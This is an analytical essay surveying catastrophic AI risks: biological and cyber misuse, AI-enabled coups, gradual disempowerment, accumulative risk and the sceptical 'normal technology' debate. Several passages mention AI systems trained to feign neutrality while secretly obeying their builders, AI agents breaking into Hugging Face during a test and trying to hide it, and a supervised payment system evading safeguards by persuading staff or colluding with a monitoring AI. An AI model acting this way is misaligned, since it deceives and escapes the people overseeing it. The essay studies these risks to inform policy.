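How much this result reassures us about later models depends on why the participants failed. If they lacked "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people acquire by watching and doing, a cleverer chatbot might not help much. Both groups did rate YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. But the models also produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. RAND, an American research organisation, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, later analysed the participants' transcripts. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models often gave incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Bad advice is a barrier that better models can remove, since they make fewer mistakes.

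Participants may also have used the models badly. One of the trial's organisers, in reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong, fit this explanation. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it and novices with AI scored 28%, but recent models scored between 55% and 61% without a human. The novices apparently discarded good answers from the AI. An AI agent that directed the work itself might waste fewer of them, though it would still need a person to do the physical work.

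### Trained people, and the developers' thresholds

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and notice bad answers. Specialists in neighbouring fields could also use AI to work in one they don't know. There are far fewer such people than novices, but they start much closer to success, so complete beginners may be the wrong people to study. The organiser writing for METR thinks that trials of expert teams are essential but will be considerably harder to run, partly because success in novel research is hard to define.

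AI developers have set capability thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) reported that OpenAI defined its "high" level in biology as meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training, enough to enable them to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI expected its coming models to reach that level. Anthropic and Google also tightened their precautions in 2025. The companies said they could no longer rule out such help, which is a weaker claim than having observed it. They had previously ruled it out because models did worse than experts in written tests, which was no longer the case.

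By November 2026 developers still had little evidence from laboratory trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus and specialists scored the plans against 14 criteria. No participant entered a laboratory, so the trial could not measure manual skill or show whether a plan would work. Reflection was only beginning laboratory trials for more capable models. It compared Beam with Kimi K3, a rival's model, to find out how much risk releasing Beam would add. That comparison is sensible for a single company, but if every company makes only that comparison, each release can add a little risk and the total can grow large without anyone having judged it acceptable.

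Some violent groups already use AI tools. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research that found militants from Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for propaganda, combat operations and the design of explosive devices. The companies' rules forbid all of these uses. The case shows that such groups will seek help from AI and sometimes get it, though helping to design explosive devices falls far short of helping to cause a pandemic.

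States differ in that they can employ their own scientists. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. Enikos's Greek account of a *New York Times* analysis says that some recent requests about pathogens seem to have come from state laboratories abroad. The purpose of these requests is hard to establish because a vaccine laboratory asks many of the same questions. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy told the newspaper that today's chatbots have had a relatively limited effect on biological risk. According to the newspaper's analysis, models trained directly on genetic data are more dangerous, and some can already design working viruses that have never existed in nature.

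### Attacks on infrastructure

A computer attack doesn't require a laboratory. A model that writes working code has produced part of the attack itself, so going from plan to execution is much easier than it was for the novices in Massachusetts, most of whom failed at that step. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm in 2026 because of its hacking ability, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

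But using computers to kill millions of people is harder than breaking into them. A hospital can go back to paper for a few days, and engineers can restart a power station. To cause a catastrophe, attackers would probably have to cut off electricity, water, fuel and communications together over a large area until food and medicine ran out, which means damaging equipment that takes months to replace. Until now, attacking hundreds of separate operators has required a large organisation with specialists in many kinds of equipment, but a small group with enough capable AI agents might be able to do it.

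Nobody has a good way to quantify the risk that people will use AI to kill or to seize power. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe that the standard methods for quantifying cyber risk assume human attackers with fairly stable abilities. Those methods do not account for AI systems that attack on their own or improve quickly. Work on catastrophic misuse consists mostly of scenarios, with few methods for estimating how likely they are. Many specialists rank biological attacks above attacks on infrastructure as a threat to life, which is reasonable but rests on judgement about what people can repair.

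### Whether mass killing could become extinction

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND tried to work out how AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team's starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. They considered only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

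The team could find no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war, though such a war would kill an appalling number of people. Even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads exploded, they could not irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did.

The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with almost 100% lethality, but to cause extinction, the attacker would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not determine whether pathogens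 were a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

The clearest threat came from industrial gases, which public debate seldom mentions. Some of them trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the plastic people produce in a year, could make the Earth uninhabitable. RAND's researchers called this a true extinction threat that might refute their hypothesis, but they were unsure what AI would contribute. Someone would have to run chemical production on that scale and hide it from every government while the planet warmed.

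According to Scientific American, an AI system could carry out any of these projects only if it aimed at extinction, controlled the relevant physical systems, persuaded or deceived people into helping, and kept working after the people who maintained it had died. The last requirement is especially hard for human killers to meet, because they would be among the victims and machines would have to finish the killing. Very few people want extinction anyway. Terrorists and governments generally kill to get something from the survivors. Deliberate killing on a catastrophic scale is therefore much more plausible than deliberate extinction.

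The RAND study is good evidence that extinction would be difficult by the means it examined. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might find means that the three researchers did not think of. The Sociable also quotes the researchers' warning that an attacker could combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons on places that a disease had spared, and that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

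### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

In August 1991, officials trying to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev sent tanks into Moscow, but the commanders of some elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days. Seizing and holding a country has always required the cooperation of thousands of people who can refuse. In 2025, Tom Davidson and others argued in their work on "AI-enabled coups" that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems can fight, watch the population, write the laws and run the ministries, a small group that commands those systems may need hardly anyone else.

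AI could help people seize power while working as they intended. A head of state could do this openly, by replacing soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally. The people who build the systems could do it covertly, by training them to appear neutral while secretly obeying their builders, and then selling them to unsuspecting armies and governments. Or the leaders of one company or agency could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, produce propaganda and develop weapons before anyone else had comparable systems.

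A seizure of power using AI would be an existential catastrophe only if it lasted. Past dictators grew old, quarrelled with their generals and faced revolts, and their successors often relaxed their rule. A workforce of machines would not age or protest, and it could watch any rival, which gives some reason to expect a longer tyranny, though not proof of a permanent one. Foreign powers with their own AI might intervene, and the ruler would have to trust systems that he might not understand. If they only appeared to obey him, his seizure of power would have brought them close to taking over themselves.

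The evidence that AI could enable a coup is thinner than the evidence for biological weapons, because the necessary systems do not exist yet and researchers cannot run a trial of a coup. But the historical premise is strong, since subordinates have stopped real coups by refusing orders, and armies and governments have obvious reasons to automate those subordinates' jobs. Developers could train systems to refuse unlawful orders, but somebody has to define what counts as unlawful, and the person best placed to change that definition may be the one planning the coup.

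### Defenders with the same tools

The obvious objection is that AI also helps police, doctors and engineers, who far outnumber terrorists and have much more money. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told The Irish Times that the information used to create a bioweapon also serves to create an antidote or a vaccine. She is right, but defenders also need time to put that knowledge to use, and how much time they need varies greatly from one field to another.

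Defenders have their best chance in software. A program's owner can use a model to find the same flaws an attacker could, and one fix protects every computer that installs it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet the users who get their most advanced capabilities, which could give defenders a head start. That advantage is smaller where operators cannot easily update old equipment, as in many factories and waterworks. It disappears if anyone can download a similarly capable model before defenders have fixed the flaws.

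Biological attacks are harder to defend against. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and deliver them. If cases of a new disease doubled every five days, 100 infections would become about 1.6 million in ten weeks. The attacker also chooses the pathogen and the timing, so defenders cannot stockpile the right vaccine in advance. Much of the defence therefore has to come before an outbreak, at points where an attacker needs something that others control. The United States has introduced new rules on orders of synthetic DNA. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. RAND recommends several layers of protection, because no single safeguard will stop everyone. Restricting the largest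 AI systems would leave a gap, because a fairly small model trained on genetic data can design new viruses.

For now, informed people put the risk of a very large outbreak in any one year well below 1%. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the result of the laboratory trial. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory skill thus roughly doubled their estimate of the risk, presumably because attackers lack other things besides skill.

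The assumption that both sides have the same tools may be false in a coup, because the plotters' advantage would come from having systems that nobody else has. The natural remedy is to spread powerful AI widely, so that courts, parliaments, rival companies and foreign governments all have it, but if it spreads widely enough, it will also reach people who want to make a virus. A government could try to treat the two dangers separately by giving many institutions access to strong general systems while limiting the most dangerous biological capabilities to vetted laboratories. It would then have to decide who does the vetting, and whoever it chose would have some power over AI.

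## Harm that nobody chooses, and the limits of the deliberate–accidental distinction

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in 2019 that people who sort AI risks into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last and most obvious step before the harm, either a person abusing the technology or a system malfunctioning. Their remedies then concentrate on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on dangerous products and punishment for culprits. But the causes of the harm and the opportunities to prevent it may go back much further.

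Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so states that mainly wanted to defend themselves had to decide whether to mobilise while still unsure what their neighbours would do. The trains ran as their designers intended, and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways contributed to the war, so the example shows only how a technology could contribute to one in this way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

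Competitive pressures also affect how people build AI systems, so an event that looks like an accident or misuse can have structural causes as well. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post that draws on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, accepts that the categories overlap. It adds that reserving the word "structural" for cases where structure is especially important leaves the category with vague boundaries. The clearest cases involve no malicious user and no malfunction. Researchers have described two ways these pressures could lead to an existential catastrophe.

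### When states and firms stop needing people

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues gave the best-known account of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They start by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, buying and protesting. The other is that these institutions can't run without people. A firm needs workers, who can resign, and customers with wages to spend. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so even a ruler who cared nothing for his subjects would have to keep many of them healthy, educated and fairly content.

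Now suppose that AI systems become cheaper and better than people at nearly all of this work. Firms replace their staff, and later their managers, because a rival that did so first would undersell them. Wages shrink as a share of income, and firms produce less for ordinary households and more for one another. Taxes on incomes and payrolls bring in most of the US federal government's revenue. If taxes on the profits of a few AI companies replaced that money, governments would have to worry much more about those companies and less about voters. They would also have less to fear from a strike or a revolt if their police and armies were automated.

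Culture could change in the same direction. If AI systems write most news and entertainment and provide much of people's company, the ideas that do well in that environment will spread, whether or not they are good for the people who hold them.

Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising, and governments that depend on their taxes have reason to relax the rules. Voters who get their information from AI systems may see nothing wrong. Eventually people have too little influence over any one of these institutions to use it to correct the others. In this scenario too, armies would have replaced the soldiers who might have refused to support a coup, but only to save money.

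The process doesn't require misaligned goals, which are the starting point of Carlsmith's argument. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a system can do what its owner wants and still add to the problem. Each firm's AI system helps it compete, but none is designed to protect humanity's influence as a whole. People might end up on comfortable allowances that they could not increase or defend. In a worse case, AI-run industries would outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities.

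### Whether votes, property and laws would be enough

People would keep much of their formal power in this scenario. They could still vote, and the shareholders who grew rich on automation would be human. Parliaments could tax the profits, share them out and forbid the use of AI in certain posts. Political rights don't depend on economic usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. People who delegate work to AI can also take it back if, as Sienicki and Sienicki put it, they still have institutions able to revise the arrangement.

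The reply is that a right can survive long after the power behind it has gone. The British monarch may still refuse assent to an Act of Parliament, but no monarch has done so since 1708. Parliament never abolished the right. Voters could find themselves in a similar position, choosing between parties that all depend on the same automated economy and the same AI advisers. (The royal family has lived comfortably all the same, so a loss of power need not mean misery. It does mean relying on the goodwill of whoever has the power now.)

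Property has similar limits. Most people own few shares, and owners who cannot follow what a company is doing will have to ask an AI system how to vote. Regulators would need AI systems to understand the industries they regulate, and a country that regulated strictly might lose business to one that didn't. The pensioners have children who work, and governments need those children.

Oil states are the nearest historical comparison, since they can also fund themselves without taxing many workers. Saudi Arabia doesn't tax its citizens' wages and has no elected national parliament. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered its main oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one while saving much of the money in a public fund. The comparison is loose, because political scientists dispute how much oil wealth weakens democracy, and even the richest oil state needs people to staff its hospitals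 and army. Still, Norway's experience suggests that good institutions can survive such wealth if they exist before it arrives. With AI, there is still time to put them in place, because employers and governments still need people.

The reply therefore refutes the view that votes and property titles are sufficient, but it doesn't show that people will fail to use them in time. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the harm would be permanent, because a slow process gives people many chances to notice it and turn back. However, they would have less bargaining power at each successive chance, so the early chances are the most valuable, and those come when there is the least evidence of harm.

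### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kulveit and colleagues describe a world that could keep running smoothly under the wrong control, while Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes one that collapses. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms from AI gradually converge and make society less resilient, until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. She contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, destroys humanity or its prospects.

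Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a society can absorb any shock smaller than 100 on some scale, and the worst shock in a typical decade measures 60. AI-assisted fraud then destroys trust in banks, fake recordings discredit elections, hackers repeatedly damage the electricity supply, and automation puts millions out of work. None of these is a catastrophe, but each lowers the society's limit by 15 points. Together they reduce it to 40, so the society can no longer absorb the worst shock of a typical decade. That shock might be a drought unrelated to AI, and investigators who looked only at the immediate cause would attribute the catastrophe to the drought alone.

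The fraud and hacking in this example are deliberate, while the unemployment is structural, so accumulative risk is not the same as structural harm. "Decisive" and "accumulative" describe how a catastrophe unfolds over time, regardless of what anyone intends.

Kasirzadeh thinks the accumulative view can reconcile positions on AI risk that look incompatible. People who work on surveillance or disinformation often see talk of extinction as a distraction from harm happening now. If that harm also weakens society's defences against something worse, then they and the people worried about extinction both have reason to reduce it. This is an advantage of her view, but the view also makes almost any harm a possible cause of extinction, and evidence that a harm is real doesn't show that it will combine with others.

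The addition in the example also leaves out repair. Banks improve their checks, courts learn to recognise fakes, and engineers harden the grid. To support Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, someone would have to show that the damage spreads faster than people repair it, and that the collapse would be irreversible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in gradual scenarios but grants that these scenarios are more realistic than overly simple ones that ignore how technology is embedded in social life.

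### Who is to blame, and who could have stopped it

If a general orders a fleet of AI-controlled drones to kill everyone in a town, the harm is deliberate and he deserves the blame. But he won't prevent it, so prevention depends on other people. The manufacturer could have built drones that refused such an order, the defence ministry could have made a second officer confirm it, and legislators could have required both safeguards. They didn't intend the harm, and they may deserve much less blame than he does, or none.

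The distinction is harder to apply when a system harms people as a means to the goal that someone gave it. Suppose a health ministry tells an AI system to keep an infection inside one city, and the system withholds medicine from patients there because those who die can't carry the infection elsewhere. No person wanted the deaths, so the harm counts as accidental. But a gas leak stops when engineers mend the pipe, whereas a system that plans may find another way to the same result after they block the first. Engineers would have to assume, as they would with a human attacker, that the system will adapt to whatever they do.

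The purpose behind a harm, even a machine's purpose, helps determine which safeguards will work. Whatever the purpose, the people able to install them in this case are the officials who let the system withhold medicine without a doctor's approval and the developers who could have tested it on a simulated epidemic first.

### Recklessness

In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

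Nobody at Uber wanted her to die, but "accident" is a poor description of a death that followed from switching off a brake. Criminal lawyers would ask whether the engineers were reckless, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A reckless person hopes that the harm won't happen but goes ahead anyway. The Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal law, ranks recklessness below causing harm on purpose or knowing that harm is practically certain, and above negligence, which is failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

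David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, complains about this gap in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. One reader took him to mean that perhaps most of the existential risk comes from negligent events that nobody intends, which belong between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that the word "accident" need not excuse anyone when a company has released a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah is right about how people talk about aircraft, but "accident" sounds like bad luck to someone hearing about AI risk for the first time, so Krueger has good reason to want another word.

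Some researchers have tried to classify AI risks by accountability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists an earlier scheme with six types. Two are weaponisation by criminals and by states, and two cover outcomes that are bigger or worse than expected. The other two are "willful indifference", which is close to recklessness, and "diffusion of responsibility".

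Whether the leading AI developers are reckless depends on whether the risk they are taking is unjustifiable. Several of their chief executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so they can't claim to have been unaware of the danger. But a surgeon who performs an operation with a 10% chance of killing the patient isn't reckless if the patient would otherwise die and has agreed to it. Developers can point to the diseases that AI might cure, or argue that a less careful rival would build the same system anyway. However, most of the people who bear the risk have never had a chance to agree to it. This lack of consent strengthens the charge of recklessness but doesn't settle it.

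A company that honestly believes a danger is negligible can't be legally reckless, however mistaken it is, so a recklessness standard gives companies an incentive not to investigate. Liability for negligence removes much of that incentive because it also covers risks that a company should have found. Neither standard deters very well when the possible harm is far larger than any company could pay for, so authorities have to do most of their work before the harm occurs.

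### Reasonable choices that add up to ruin

Competition can also produce a disaster without recklessness. Suppose ten firms are deciding whether to hand their management over to AI systems. Each firm that does so gains 3 units of profit, but its handover makes the economy a little harder for people to control, which costs all ten firms 1 unit each. A firm is therefore 2 units better off if it goes ahead, whatever the other nine do. If all ten go ahead, each gains 3 units and loses 10, for a net loss of 7. A firm that holds back alone loses 9, and the damage to everyone else falls by only a tenth.

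With n firms, a private gain of b from each handover and a cost of k to every firm, this trap exists whenever

k < b < n × k.

Each handover benefits the firm that makes it (the left-hand inequality) but harms the group (the right-hand one). With more competitors, a wider range of temptations can ruin them all. States can face the same problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that if AI helps attackers more than defenders, governments will feel more pressure to break into one another's computer networks before a crisis begins, even if they would all prefer that nobody did.

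It is hard to blame any one of the ten firms much, because none could have prevented the outcome alone and the one that tried would have suffered most. A rule that bound all ten would have left each firm at 0 instead of −7, so the power to prevent the harm lay with whoever could impose such a rule. Inside a country, that is usually a legislature or a regulator. No comparable authority exists above states, but governments sometimes manage to bind themselves, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

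Specialists take this kind of risk seriously. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* reports that the experts assessed 24 risks for the years 2025 to 2030, and that competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power were among the five with the highest expected severity. The experts held AI developers and those who govern AI primarily responsible for dealing with the risks, but judged users and other affected people the most vulnerable.

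### Ninety-five published scenarios

In November 2026 the news agency RBC-Ukraine reported on a review of published scenarios for AI catastrophe. Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech, a research group, co-wrote the review. The reviewers screened 3,184 documents and kept 58 that described at least one complete path to human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia. They grouped the 95 scenarios in these documents into eight families.

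Three of the families involve a seizure of power by AI, whether by one uncontrolled system, several independent systems or a coordinated group. A fourth, separate from these better-known takeovers, has people gradually handing over authority until they lose control. Two concern power among people, through totalitarian rule supported by AI or through inequality that deepens as workers lose their jobs. The last two are inventions with fatal consequences and automated warfare. The reviewers set out a sequence of events for each family so that experts can judge each stage separately and watch for early signs of it. RBC-Ukraine also gives scenario counts for three broader groups, but they add up to 64 instead of 95, so they can't be used to work out how the scenarios are distributed.

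Even correct counts would not measure likelihood, as the reviewers warn. An author who divides one kind of takeover into ten variants adds ten scenarios without making a takeover any more likely. Twenty papers may repeat a story because it was told well in one influential book, while the most likely route to disaster may appear in only one paper or none. The reviewers also say their list isn't exhaustive.

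The way researchers search for scenarios affects which ones they find. *Solving the Right Problem*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, is the project page of what is probably the same review. The team took its initial documents from academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to keep AI systems' goals in line with human ones. Its contributors have thought a great deal about takeovers. The team also excluded work on bias, privacy or misinformation that didn't connect them to an existential outcome. That rule makes sense for a review of existential risk, but it leaves out many studies of the smaller harms that Kasirzadeh thinks could accumulate.

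Likelihood has to be judged separately. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse*, for example, rates how likely each of its scenarios is under stated background assumptions, and separately rates the chance that the scenario would end in existential catastrophe. Nuclear engineers have had a firmer basis for such estimates. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, they estimated the probability of a catastrophic failure by breaking it down into smaller events and assigning a probability to each. Jackson and colleagues note that such methods assume people can specify in advance how a system might fail, an assumption that fits general-purpose AI poorly. It fits structural harm even less well, since every part may be working as its makers intended.

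## The sceptical case against AI catastrophe

Most sceptics about AI catastrophe accept that AI will change a great deal. Some think that organisations will adopt it slowly and keep it under control. Some philosophers argue that the case for catastrophe is flawed even if organisations are careless. Other critics doubt that today's methods will lead to advanced AI, or distrust those who warn of catastrophe. These views are independent of one another, and some have held up much better than others.

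### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor wrote the best-known sceptical essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that its effects depend on how people adopt it, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so a normal technology can still have large effects.

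Some sceptics expect AI's large effects to take decades. A new method changes little until somebody builds a product with it and organisations rearrange their work around the product. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers to benefit from it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results had partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

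Learning is also slower when mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms nobody. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because engineers had to try each improvement on real roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool. They accept that AI systems may go on becoming more capable indefinitely, but argue that a capable system has to acquire power before it can threaten anyone. Many safety researchers doubt that people can keep AI from acquiring power, so they try to make sure that a powerful system would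 have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate instead on keeping AI from acquiring that power.

Suppose an AI system pays a company's bills. The company can let it pay only suppliers on an approved list, have a simple program block any payment above $10,000, and ask the bank to hold each payment for a day so that staff can reverse it. None of these safeguards depends on the system's goals, and none requires staff to approve every payment. Engineers have used limits on access, automatic cut-offs and reversible actions for decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to work for AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest audits, continuous monitoring, and using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones.

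"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect that its owners would then withdraw it, long before anyone put it in charge of something important. A system might also behave well only until it had power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of AI. They don't think competition will undermine these precautions. They point out that regulators ended races to cut corners on safety in meatpacking, steamboats and aviation, and that among self-driving car companies the cautious Waymo has outlasted the more aggressive Cruise.

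Two limits of the essay matter to the question of catastrophe. It leaves out military AI, where secrecy and rivalry between states make ordinary regulation hardest. It also describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, and a person could agree with them about that while still thinking there is a one in ten chance of a very bad outcome.

### Six replies from the AI Futures Project

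The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superintelligent. Its members expect recursive self-improvement to begin in two to ten years and to overturn most claims about what AI cannot do. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses.

The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to decide on a policy, and another found that use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures include anyone who uses AI at all, so they don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already pointed out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.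 The AI Futures Project's stronger point is that AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have it, and recursive self-improvement needs only a few companies to do so.

It also denies that AI progress has a fixed speed limit. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars took may reflect how much data current methods need. One reader fairly objected that teenagers start with bodily skills that took evolution a very long time to produce, but this doesn't show that machines must always learn slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but exponential growth is also continuous and can still be too fast for anyone to keep up with.

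Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent because intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale. The AI Futures Project replies that size has many dimensions too, yet a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Narayanan and Kapoor also say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, says that Garry Kasparov long maintained that a person and a computer together would beat the best chess computer alone, but that from about 2013 the person contributed nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess and attribute it to the machine's speed. But if "people with AI" includes people who merely pass on the machine's answers, the claim that AI can't surpass them is true by definition and so isn't reassuring.

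The disagreement about control is the most important one. The AI Futures Project thinks safeguards like those in the bill-paying example are valuable while systems are roughly as capable as people, and could buy time. It doubts that they would hold against something much cleverer. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security and still worry that their employees might be working for the enemy. The bill-paying system might persuade a clerk to add a false supplier to the list, or cooperate with another AI system that monitored the payments. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer depends heavily on their prediction that AI will not become superhumanly persuasive.

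Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if further research might show that it is really zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled that out. Nuclear war is not speculative by this definition, because its probability reflects uncertainty about how events will unfold. The AI Futures Project replies that unknown facts could also settle the question of nuclear war, such as whether a leader already plans an invasion, and that the two cases differ only in degree. It adds that in March 2020 many people dismissed the forecast of a coronavirus pandemic because it relied on unproven assumptions. Both points are sound, but Narayanan and Kapoor never say that a speculative risk is small or that governments should ignore it, though they do distrust numerical estimates of it.

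The last dispute is about how far ahead to plan. Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to plan beyond the world they describe. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when nobody could usefully have planned for computers. The AI Futures Project answers that some problems, such as antibiotic resistance, would have been much easier to deal with decades earlier. But it still considers Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", partly because both sides want companies to report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

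### How the predictions have fared

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that there is therefore less reason to worry about the speed of development. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them and before regulators or cautious institutions such as hospitals had a chance to object.

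Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They still think that control deserves extra investment more than alignment does, and that known methods would have prevented the attack. They also point out that the agents' behaviour was discovered while they were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. This is evidence for gradual progress with visible warnings. But a leading company had the right safeguards and didn't use them, which is a problem for a theory that relies on companies using them.

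Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. That prediction hasn't failed yet, but it looks doubtful. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites findings from the Forecasting Research Institute that language models have overtaken the median member of the public and trail the best human forecasters by about 20%. If the trend continues, they will match the best forecasters by the middle of 2027.

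On persuasion, the same critique cites a controlled study in which GPT-4 usually beat people in one-to-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to the listener. That counts against the idea that human persuaders are close to the limit of what is possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was only about persuading people to act against their own interests, and people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. The critique also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases show that chatbots can contribute to terrible harm, but not that they are more persuasive than a manipulative person.

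The sceptics' argument that adoption will be slow has held up best. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that they may be completely right about this, and that they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Software is the main exception. The critique says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of its own code. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect more time before the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because that loss requires AI to spread through the whole economy. It is a much weaker reason to discount the risk of an accident that begins inside an AI company.

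### Two meanings of "intelligence"

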